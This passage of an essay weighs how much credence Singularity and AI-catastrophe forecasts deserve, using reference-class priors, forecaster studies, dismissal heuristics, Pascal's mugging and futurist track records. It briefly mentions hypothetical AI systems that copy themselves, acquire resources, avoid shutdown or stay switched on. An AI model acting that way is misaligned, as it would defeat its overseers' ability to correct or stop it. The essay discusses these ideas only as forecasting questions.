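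A rule devised by the mathematician Laplace turns such a record into a probability. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). After a hundred failed prophecies, the next one would have about a 1 percent chance of coming true, and it would take 998 failures to lower that to 1 in 1,000. So even a long list of failures leaves the probability far above one in a million.

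The list of past predictions used to set the prior also has to be fair. "Failed prophecies" is a class chosen by outcome, so everything in it failed by definition. "Predictions that technology would transform society" is a fairer class, but it has to include the predictions that were right. Predictions of human extinction are harder to judge by their track record, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

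Other people can choose other reference classes. Someone who expects AI to end humanity can point out that nearly every species has died out, including every other human species. Someone who expects human-level AI can point to the things scientists set out to build and eventually built. None of these comparisons is obviously illegitimate, and they give very different priors.

### Davidson's priors

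Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to use several classes at once in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He considered only the first of Vinge's steps, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money. He asked what someone should believe if they knew how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had built AGI yet, but nothing about how close researchers were.

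He treats each year of research as a trial. The chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

where 1/*N* is the chance that the first trial would succeed, *n* is the number of failures so far, and *v* sets how quickly failures lower the estimate (a larger *v* means more slowly). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. With 64 failed years by 2020, it gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20 percent for AGI by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 there was an even chance of AGI in the first year, and a 91 percent chance within ten. Davidson rejects it for that reason, and uses reference classes to choose *N* instead.

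If *v* is 1, the chance of success within the next *m* years is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). The last column below gives this chance for the 16 years from 2020 to 2036.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3,000 to 1/50, cautiously 1/300 | 0.5% to 12%, cautiously 4% |
| Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 9% |
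| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6% |

Davidson considers the first class the most informative. He lists 11 scientific and technological successes, which took a median of 75 years, and lowers his estimate because the list leaves out failures. The second class is a check against estimates that are too high. If the method gave each of ten transformative technologies a high chance of arriving soon, it would predict an implausible number of revolutions per decade.

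The third class addresses the common objection that AGI would change the world too much to be realistic. To estimate how much this should count against the forecast, Davidson asks how often changes that large have happened. Assuming two in history, and allowing for the faster progress of recent times, he gets an upper limit of about 1 in 130 per year. At that limit, there would still be an even chance of success within 129 years of starting, so the size of the change falls far short of ruling AGI out. He warns that history may contain no development comparable to AGI, which makes the figure shaky.

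Davidson settles on a first-year chance of 1/300, with anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 acceptable. The probability rises if trials are units of research effort or computing power instead of years, because he expects both to grow quickly. He averages these versions, gives an initial weight of 10 percent to AGI being impossible, and arrives at an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1 to 18 percent) and 20 percent by 2100 (range 5 to 35 percent).

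Sixty-four years of failure matter little, because they lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5 percent therefore can't base that mainly on AI's past disappointments. They must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

The starting date can matter a great deal. People have always tried to save labour, so a doubter could say that the trials began in 5000 BC. With a first-year chance of 1/100, the probability by 2036 then drops from 8.9 percent to 0.22 percent. But this gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by the technological progress made in it, the probability rises to 5 percent.

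A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a guide to the method, called it "useless", arguing that research has no clear first trial from which to estimate the odds of later ones. Davidson admits that the trials are unrealistic, but argues that his inputs affect the results more than the trials do. When he modelled AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order, the yearly chance of AGI started much lower, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the chance in his original model.

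The more serious limitation is that the method deliberately ignores how close researchers are to AGI. If nobody counts the systems of late 2026 as AGI, the formula includes six more years of failure than it did in 2020. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036 is then 2.6 percent, regardless of what machines have learned to do since 2020. Ignoring that progress is acceptable in a prior, but it means the figure is not a current forecast.

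AGI is also only the first of three steps to the Singularity. Multiplying Davidson's 20 percent for AGI by Nielsen's widest ranges for the other two steps gives a probability of between 0.4 and 16 percent for the Singularity by 2100.

### King's 12,000-year trend

Economic growth is another reference class. King, who made the selection argument discussed earlier, uses it to argue against the idea that AI will destroy humanity. He starts from a bleak prior, because most possible arrangements of matter contain no people. But for about 12,000 years, the value of what people consume has grown along a curve that looks straight on logarithmic scales, despite all kinds of disasters. King thinks people should therefore expect a future with plenty of things that humans like.

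The reply is that the same curve breaks down in 2047. It plots output against the number of years left until that date, and output goes to infinity as that number goes to zero. On the simplest such curve, output doubles every time the remaining years halve, so it would double between 2007 and 2027, again by 2037, and again by 2042. The curve gives no usable values after 2047. King accepts the problem and adds that without the trend, his bleak prior comes back.

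Taken literally, the long-run trend in output implies something unprecedented within a few decades, though it seems to imply more of the same. There is good reason not to take it literally. World population also grew faster and faster for much of the 20th century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. If output levels off in the same way, it won't become infinite in 2047, but doubters can no longer argue that the long trend will simply continue.

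### Thorstad's case and the replies

Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. He considers the hypothesis that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by about as much as human intelligence exceeds that of mice. In one model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad says that showing that such growth is possible isn't enough. He thinks its defenders must give "many excellent reasons" to expect it, and that until they do, people should give it a low probability.

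He adds four reasons to expect slower growth:

- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
- A single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of a program can be made faster and the rest can't, the program will never run more than ten times faster.
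- Growth runs into physical limits, such as energy, heat, and the size of atoms.
- Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements.

Thorstad then argues that the leading defences of the hypothesis are too weak to overcome these doubts. The philosopher David Chalmers claims that more intelligent designers will always produce proportionately more intelligent machines. His main evidence is that Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person, helped produce the computer, while the average person produced nothing comparable. Thorstad points out that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom's model depends on improvement becoming easier as machines become more intelligent.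 He supports this with the steady growth of computer hardware, but that growth required far more research effort over time.

This last point is a strong objection to Bostrom's model, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, the effort needed to double chip capacity rose 18-fold. At one doubling every two years, each doubling took only about 14 percent more effort than the one before. If machines did the research, and each doubling of their ability also doubled the research they did per month, each doubling would take a little over half as long as the last. Progress can accelerate even as ideas become harder to find, provided the number of effective researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

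Thorstad's other reasons cast doubt on that condition. Doubling the number of chips may not double the amount of useful research, and factories and experiments take time. But his evidence on performance is less decisive than it looks. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each 400-point gain multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to a given opponent's by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in that ratio. On bottlenecks, a September 2026 article listed on Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page argues that data shortages will slow an intelligence explosion but won't prevent it.

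The prior should also depend on how much the hypothesis claims. Machines no more intelligent than people, but which can be copied like software and run faster, might transform the world without the growth in intelligence that Thorstad doubts. He treats weaker economic claims of this kind as a separate matter that deserves serious consideration. A low prior for the version he doubts therefore doesn't automatically apply to every forecast called the Singularity.

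### How much evidence a low prior needs

Suppose a doubter gives the Singularity a prior of 1 in 1,000 (odds of 1 to 999), which is lower than Nielsen's floor. Now suppose three pieces of evidence turn up, each ten times as likely if the Singularity is coming as it would be otherwise.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| One piece | 10 to 999 | 1% |
| Two pieces | 100 to 999 | 9% |
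| Three pieces | 1,000 to 999 | 50% |

A fourth piece of evidence would bring the probability to 91 percent. From a prior of one in a million, reaching even odds would take six pieces. A low prior can therefore justify strong doubt before anyone looks at the evidence, but not ignoring a few good pieces of it.

The multiplication works only if the pieces are independent, meaning that for someone who already knew whether the Singularity was coming, learning one piece wouldn't make the others any more or less probable. If the second piece largely follows from the first, it adds less. If the second is worth only 3 to 1 given the first, and the third only 1.5 to 1 given the first two, the three together multiply the odds by 45 instead of 1,000, and the probability reaches only about 4 percent.

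Evidence for the Singularity often overlaps. Kurzweil plots exponential curves for transistors, phones, internet hosts, DNA sequencing and brain scanning, but cheaper chips help drive several of them, so the five curves are much weaker evidence than five independent trends would be. Expert surveys have a similar problem. Bostrom uses them in place of Kurzweil's arguments, but Fisher and Severini suspect that many of the experts had absorbed those arguments. About 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences organized by the people running the polls. If the experts' opinions rest on the arguments, treating both as separate evidence counts the arguments twice.

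Doubters can make the same mistake. Thorstad's reasons for doubt include the extraordinary nature of the claim, the scarcity of ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits. But the last three are a large part of why sustained explosive growth has been rare. Someone who sets a low prior because such growth is rare, then lowers it further by the full weight of each obstacle, counts much of the same evidence twice.

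### Why forecasters disagree

If people disagreed mainly about the evidence, sharing it should bring their views closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a test of this that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The 22 participants disagreed sharply about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. Eleven were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The other 11 were concerned about the risk, and all were experts in the field. Over eight weeks, the sceptics read and argued for a median of 80 hours and the concerned participants for a median of 31.

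The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The final gap in odds is a factor of about 200, more than two pieces of ten-to-one evidence would close. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so the disagreement wasn't a simple misunderstanding.

The researchers also asked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. The best one was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between them on average, mainly because the concerned person would worry less if evaluators found no such ability.

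People who agree on what happened may still disagree about how strong the evidence is. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate from about 0.1 percent to 1 percent, which implies a likelihood ratio of nearly ten to one for the sceptics as a group. The same finding would raise one concerned participant's estimate from 22.9 to 30.5 percent, a ratio of only about 1.5 to one.

The two groups differed much less about whether powerful machines were coming. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90 percent, and the concerned group's was 88 percent. Using 90 percent for the first step of Nielsen's calculation raises his lower bound on the probability of the Singularity from 0.2 to 1.8 percent. But the groups disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping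 the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent.

Rosenberg and colleagues link much of the remaining disagreement to different views of how the world works. The sceptics tended to assume that it usually changes slowly. The concerned started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Each group's answer follows naturally from the reference class it used. The concerned also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

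The study can't show how common either view is, because its 22 participants were recruited because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, helped find the concerned participants. The questions were also about catastrophe, which is only one possible outcome of the Singularity.

Fisher and Severini reach a similar conclusion by reading the debate's main texts instead of questioning forecasters. They divide the participants into "transformationalists" and sceptics, who disagree about whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can usefully forecast, and whether progress will keep accelerating. They argue that technical knowledge doesn't settle any of these questions, and they place a heavy burden of proof on the transformationalists, who must defend a position on all three. That burden is heaviest for people like Kurzweil, who consider the Singularity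 inevitable, and much lighter for someone who gives it a 5 percent chance. Davidson also sets his prior without assuming that exponential progress will continue.

A disagreement between Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis suggests that evidence can decide part of the dispute. Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, argues that Kurzweil's exponential curves are the early parts of S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when the levelling off will come. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of the population. In the United States it has reached about 92 percent. Modis had the right shape for the curve but set the ceiling too low, which only later data could show.

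## When is refusing to examine a forecast lazy?

Someone can decline to read about the Singularity without having any view of how probable it is. People hear far more strange claims than they can check, and most of those claims are false. Such a person uses the science-fiction objection as a rule for deciding what to examine, and it may be worth using even if it identifies false forecasts only slightly better than chance. Defenders of the forecast tend to call the refusal lazy, and sometimes they are right.

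### Absurd or merely silly

In his 2007 essay *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky tried to explain what people are doing when they call a prediction absurd. People often judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. The absurdity heuristic is the same habit in reverse, so the less typical something looks, the less probable it seems. It usually gives the right answer, for example that eggs won't unscramble themselves and water won't flow uphill.

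Yudkowsky thought that dismissing claims because they sound absurd becomes a bias in three situations. People may know a law that should overrule their first impression, as when a calculation shows that a helium balloon will rise although most objects fall. They may have research that should overrule it, but find the result too odd to accept. Or the world may change so much that first impressions are no guide, which he thought was usually true of the future. In 1913, prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud for telling investors that the human voice would cross the Atlantic before long. Yudkowsky concluded that over the last few centuries, people who cried "Absurd!" would have done better to say "I don't know".

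A commenter objected that the examples were selected from claims that sounded absurd and then came true. This matters because the best response to such claims depends on how often they come true. Suppose that calling a claim absurd means giving it a 1 percent chance, that "I don't know" means 50 percent, and that one such claim in ten comes true. Each person's score over ten claims is the product of the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. Calling every claim absurd scores 0.99⁹ × 0.01, or 0.9 percent, while saying "I don't know" each time scores 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1 percent. Calling them all absurd scores worse only if more than about 15 percent come true. But giving every claim a 10 percent chance would score 3.9 percent, so absurdity can be real evidence against a claim and still make people much too confident that it is false.

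Defenders of the Singularity often accuse doubters of "absurdity bias". Anissimov and Mijic define this as a gut rejection of an idea "even though the evidence supports it" in *Thinking About the Future*, part of a series on the Singularity for the magazine *GOOD*. Their example is evolution, which millions of Americans reject because descent from a monkey sounds absurd. The label fits there because biologists have the evidence. Defenders of the Singularity would have to show that the evidence favours it before they could fairly apply the label to doubters.

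Anders Sandberg, who studied the risks of future technology at Oxford, prefers to speak of a silliness heuristic, because people also dismiss ideas for reasons unrelated to their probability. He distinguishes four kinds of silliness:

- **Epistemic:** the claim is nonsense, offends common sense, has a tiny prior, or lacks credible experts.
- **Practical:** the listener would do nothing differently if the claim were true.
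- **Social:** the idea has low status, and the listener would look foolish for considering it.
- **Political:** discussing the idea would harm the community, or it violates something people hold sacred.

Only epistemic silliness bears on whether the Singularity will happen, but practical silliness is still a good reason not to read about it. A dentist who would live the same way whatever the answer loses little by skipping the subject. The social and political kinds can hurt the listener, and can badly hurt a junior researcher with a reputation to build. But that harm comes from being seen to take an idea seriously, which anyone can avoid by reading a paper in private.

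In Sandberg's account, silliness also spreads by association, so research can look silly because newspapers illustrate it with red-eyed robots.

### Krueger's eight heuristics

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger made the case for not looking more fully than most of the people who rely on it. His 2019 list, which includes the claim that Hollywood invented the worry about AI, has eight heuristics that count against scenarios in which AI takes over:

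1. Only outsiders such as Elon Musk voice the concern.
2. People who feared earlier technologies were usually wrong.
3. Nobody can explain concretely how it would happen.
4. It comes straight from science fiction.
5. Nobody can test it.
6. It is too extreme.
7. It doesn't fit researchers' experience of their own systems, which are "dumb as doorknobs".
8. It is too far off to plan for.

Krueger wrote these objections from the viewpoint of someone who has barely encountered the arguments, and he thinks many of the objections rest on misunderstandings. But he doesn't much blame a researcher who relies on them, because even considering an argument takes time. He thinks machine-learning researchers should not refuse to consider the danger when someone they respect or know personally makes a good case for it. He is ambivalent about whether researchers who have seen only a few headlines about Musk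 have any obligation to consider it.

The duty to examine a forecast depends on who is asking. A respected colleague doesn't vouch for every strange idea, so one who vouches for this idea has already done some screening, much more than goes into a headline about a celebrity.

The list annoyed some safety researchers, and a senior one complained that Krueger had written several entries as straw men, which put people off the discussion. Another commenter distinguished two complaints about testing. The first is that good work is much harder when results come back slowly, which kept the commenter out of the field for years. The second is that nobody should believe an untested claim, which is a worse rule because people often have to act on a claim about the future before anyone can test it.

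One commenter, who summarized safety research for a newsletter, knew the arguments well and still found six of the eight heuristics compelling. The exceptions were the claims that only outsiders worry and that it is all science fiction. This is only one reader's opinion, but it makes sense. Someone who has read the argument for a forecast still has reason to consider the poor record of similar warnings, but much less reason to consider the forecast's resemblance to a film.

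Some of the entries are also out of date. In May 2023, many of the best-known AI scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Field (2025) recounts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Few researchers in late 2026 would compare their best systems to doorknobs. Anyone who ran these checks in 2019 and decided not to examine the forecast should run them again.

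### What is an hour's checking worth?

Suppose that 1 strange claim in 1,000 is true and that checking a claim takes an hour. Checking 1,000 claims then costs 1,000 hours and turns up one true claim on average, so it pays only if a true claim is worth more than 1,000 hours to the person who finds it. In general, checking pays when

*p* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the claim is true, *V* is the value of finding out if it is, and *c* is the cost of checking. Most strange claims fail this test, and ignoring them is sensible.

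Real checkers also make mistakes. Suppose the checker always recognizes the true claim but also accepts 1 in 100 false claims and wastes 20 hours on each. That adds about 200 hours per 1,000 claims, so a true claim must now be worth more than 1,200 hours to justify the checking.

The table compares three policies for a batch of 1,000 claims, only one of which is true and worth 10,000 hours. Under the last policy, the person looks at every claim for three minutes, which is enough to discard nine in ten of the false claims but has a one in ten chance of discarding the true one. They then spend an hour checking each remaining claim.

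| Policy | Correct verdicts | Hours spent | Hours gained | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss everything | 99.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check everything | 99.0% | 1,200 | 10,000 | +8,800 |
| Look briefly, then check | 99.9% | 170 | 9,000 | +8,830 |

Dismissing every forecast is right 99.9 percent of the time, but it is still the worst of the three policies. An accuracy rate weights all mistakes equally, but missing a true forecast loses 10,000 hours, while a false alarm wastes only 20.

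With lower stakes, the order changes. If the true claim were worth only 500 hours, checking everything would lose 700 hours, and dismissing everything would be better. The brief look would still come out about 280 hours ahead, because it pays whenever a true claim is worth more than about 190 hours. So a busy person doesn't need to study every strange claim, but does need a good first look. Asking whether a claim sounds like science fiction is one option, and a quick one. Reading Good's argument is nearly as quick, though, and it gives the reader something to find fault with. (Experimenters have tested whether a science-fiction setting by itself makes people read with less effort.)

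The value *V* also differs from person to person. Knowing whether the Singularity is coming is worth far more to somebody who builds AI systems or writes laws about them than to the dentist. Refusing to examine a forecast can therefore be negligent for a developer or lawmaker, even if it can be a sensible way for the dentist to save effort.

### Rules that almost always work

*Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, is a set of parables about this problem. In one, the security guard of a pillow shop comes to assume that every noise at night is the wind, and stops checking. He is right 99.9 percent of the time, and Alexander says the shop could replace him with a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it.

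In another parable, a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest experts sometimes raise a false alarm, and the queen punishes them for it, while she promotes members of a cult that always predicts no eruption. After 500 years, all her advisers belong to the cult, and then the volcano erupts. The cult's forecast has a 99.9 percent chance of being right in any given year, but the chance of at least one eruption in 500 years is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent.

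Alexander's main worry is false confidence. Suppose someone starts out 99.9 percent sure that an invention won't change everything, consults several experts who agree, and becomes 99.999 percent sure. That treats the experts' agreement as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100 to 1. If the experts all followed the rule that inventions never change everything, the ratio is 1 to 1, and the person should have stayed at 99.9 percent. Likewise, agreement among people who dismiss the Singularity because of how it sounds is not evidence against it.

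*Rock is Strong*, a reply by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, defends such rules. One of Alexander's characters is a doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin. Mowshowitz estimates that she would see 160,000 patients in a career and miss perhaps three cancers, one of them untreatable. She would also spare a great many people needless tests and treatment, and he thinks that makes her better than the average doctor. Her case differs from the volcano because her false alarms would also do harm. Mowshowitz also points out that the guard, unlike a rock, will get up if somebody shouts "Stop! Thief!" A rule of ignoring noises is useful to a person who drops it when the evidence is strong.

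Mowshowitz also doubts the figure of 99.9 percent. It fits claims that physics rules out, such as perpetual motion machines, but not everything that sounds ridiculous. He doubts that someone who mocked every odd Covid treatment would be right even 98 percent of the time. The Singularity belongs with the less certain cases, because no known law of physics forbids a machine that surpasses people. Thorstad and others have serious objections to it, but these objections concern how fast intelligence can grow.

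### Distrusting clever arguments

Checking an argument doesn't help someone who can't tell a good argument from a bad one, and Alexander thinks most people are in this position more often than they realize. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. The book seemed obviously correct, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive and contradicted one another. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to trust the professors of archaeology, however good the next argument sounded.

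Alexander gives a Bayesian reason for this. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the listener should keep their prior. He thinks most people would, most of the time, meet with disaster if they acted on every argument they couldn't refute, because any swindler could talk them into anything.

Scott Alexander's "epistemic learned helplessness", the habit of not being moved by arguments you can't judge, is the best defence of someone who can't find the flaw in the case for the Singularity but still doesn't accept it. Singularity arguments are long, abstract and hard to test, so listeners have good reason to distrust their own sense of being convinced. But the defence covers only fields where the listener really can't judge, and Alexander still trusts his own reasoning in most others. He also admits that people who never learn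 this helplessness, though more likely to become terrorists or believe Velikovsky's pseudohistory, are the only ones who can discover that a basic belief is wrong.

The defence also leaves open what the prior should be. Alexander could defer to the archaeologists because they agreed, but AI experts disagree about the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects their guesses at the probability of an AI catastrophe, which range from zero (Yann LeCun) through about 50 percent (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100 percent (Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy). Someone who defers to experts this divided has to remain unsure, which doesn't justify dismissing the danger outright.

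### Pascal's mugging

If high stakes can justify an hour's attention, it seems anyone could demand attention for anything by naming high enough stakes. Yudkowsky named this problem in his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out with all the atoms in the universe. The stranger is very unlikely to be telling the truth, but the number of victims is so large that the expected loss from refusing is still enormous. Yudkowsky had no solution, though he said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay.

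*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue between a mugger and the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who has 10 livres in his wallet. Pascal sees perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would take the wallet and return with ten times the money. The mugger offers 2,000 times the money, which would be a bargain at those odds, but Pascal refuses because he trusts the bigger promise much less. The mugger then claims magic powers and offers extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance of receiving them at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected return is now 100 days, and Pascal values his wallet at only one day, so he hands it over.

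Pascal's earlier answer was better. If the mugger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his promise to repay ten times the money, the expected return is a hundredth of what Pascal hands over. If doubling the promise at least halves its credibility, the expected return never rises above that hundredth, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more. Listeners can protect their attention in the same way, by estimating the stakes of a forecast themselves and growing more suspicious as the forecaster raises them.

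A cruder answer, proposed by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714, is to treat very small probabilities as zero. But any cut-off is arbitrary, and someone can get a large risk under it by measuring the risk over shorter periods. For example, a risk of about 1 in 100 per century is only about 1 in 10,000 per year.

The commenter who kept six of Krueger's heuristics prefers that people with limited time attend to scenarios they have some reason to think likely. For example, the universe might be a simulation whose makers will shut it down unless people build a tower to the Moon. Nobody can rule this out, but nobody has any reason to expect it either, and the makers might just as well shut it down because people built the tower. Forecasters do give a reason to expect the Singularity, whether or not that reason is good enough.

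The usual estimates are far too high to count as a Pascal's mugging. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* says the term requires tiny probabilities as well as vast stakes, though people sometimes misapply it to high stakes alone. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent, about 12 trillion times the probability Pascal gave the mugger. At 0.12 percent, spending an hour checking the forecast is worthwhile if the answer would be worth more than about 830 hours if the forecast is right. The stakes don't have to be astronomical for a legislator or an AI engineer to reach that threshold.

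The probability that one person's effort will change the outcome is a separate matter, and may be tiny. The Forum's entry compares working on such risks to voting, where a single vote very rarely decides anything, yet few people would call the case for voting a Pascal's mugging. The comparison doesn't oblige everyone to study AI, though. Someone with no realistic way to affect the outcome can still set the forecast aside on grounds of practical silliness.

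### Telling thrift from laziness

A person who skips the subject to save time can fairly say "I haven't looked into it", but if they say "it won't happen", they are treating a rule about what to examine as an estimate of probability. A rule that is right 99.9 percent of the time still leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. Reducing that chance to one in a billion would take three independent arguments, each as reliable as the rule, and finding them would take the time the person wanted to save.

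Alexander accepts a version of this duty in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. He had mocked a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, and a reader asked whether he was guilty of absurdity bias. He replied that every argument rests on a premise its author finds too obvious to defend, so nobody can avoid such judgements. He thought it was fine to stop at "that's absurd" when the whole audience agrees, but not when claiming to settle a question that people disagree about. People plainly disagree about the Singularity, so that limit applies to it. Alexander also thought he should not exaggerate how much thought he had given the plan, because readers might count his mockery as additional evidence.

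Sandberg argues that the effort people put into checking a claim should grow with its probability, its importance if true, and the future effort that an answer would save. If astronomers disagreed about whether a large asteroid would hit the Earth, most people would happily pay them to find out, even if a collision was unlikely, but almost nobody would pay for a study of the risk from summoning demons. A government that funds AI on a large scale but won't give one official a week to examine the Singularity is treating it as no more probable than the demons, and needs a reason for doing so.

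The clearest sign of laziness is repeating the same objection after a fair hearing of the argument. Someone who reads Good's argument and says again that it sounds like a film has not responded to it. A sceptic can change their objection and still reject the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics weren't lazy, because although they still disagreed after weeks of debate, they disagreed about how quickly the world changes and what counts as evidence.

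Field's survey gives some idea of how many experts have heard the arguments behind such forecasts. Of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, only 21 percent knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15 percent thought humans could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

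Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the evidence is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. Roughly 9 percent of the respondents were safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and worry more, and their answers could explain part of the correlation. Scepticism may also cause unfamiliarity, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to learn its terms. Field also gave participants a short text to read, which produced no clear change in their views, but a text that takes under five minutes is too short to present the arguments fairly.

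Believers can also be lazy by using a quick label to avoid an argument, such as when they answer every doubt about the Singularity with "absurdity bias" and never read Thorstad on why growth might slow.

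## How forecasts that sounded like fiction have turned out

People who dismiss the Singularity often argue that forecasts of this kind have failed in the past. Several people have tried to measure how often such forecasts come true. Their estimates for one forecaster, Ray Kurzweil, range from 3 to 86 percent, so the result depends heavily on how they counted.

### Three novelists, 458 predictions

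The largest count covers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-20th-century science fiction. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned it. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and people often replied that past thinkers had been bad at predicting the future. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he says he searched for the phrase "Big Three" and took the names that came up. He wanted people famous for entertaining readers rather than for being right.

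Arb Research spent about eight weeks on the work. Its staff gathered about a third of the writers' non-fiction, 475 files of books, essays and interviews, and searched it for predictions. Scorers marked each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous (which included near misses). They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something prescient with no trend to go on. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated ones. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

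| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ignoring ambiguous | Share right, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 37% |

Karnofsky admits that no benchmark exists for a good forecasting record, and that readers have to judge for themselves how hard the predictions were. Asimov impressed him most. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and books on their phone screens and only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Clarke's correct predictions less striking because many of them said that progress would be unexciting. Heinlein did badly, getting only one right out of his 17 difficult predictions with a clear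 outcome.

Heinlein also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it. Contradictory predictions like these guarantee one hit and one miss, so a score of 50 percent doesn't by itself show foresight.

### What counts as a hit

The engineer and blogger Dan Luu got much lower figures in *futurist predictions*. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions as written, though he gave credit for any that came true for a different reason than the futurist gave. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent right, Kurzweil 7 percent (4 of 59), and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 percent. The predictions of others, including Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*, were mostly too vague to score.

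Part of the gap between these figures and Arb's arises because Luu counts near misses as misses, while Karnofsky leaves out both near misses and ambiguous cases. This difference can't explain much of the gap, because counting all 69 of the omitted cases as misses would lower the novelists' combined score only from 44 to 37 percent.

Vague wording may matter more. Arb marked as right a statement that the computer's power to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Luu refuses to score claims like that, since they are true whatever happens, and he also refuses to score claims that a trend already under way will grow somewhat more important. Suppose that 20 of a forecaster's 100 predictions can't fail, and that 24 of the other 80 come true. The forecaster scores 44 percent if all 100 count, and 30 percent if only the 80 do.

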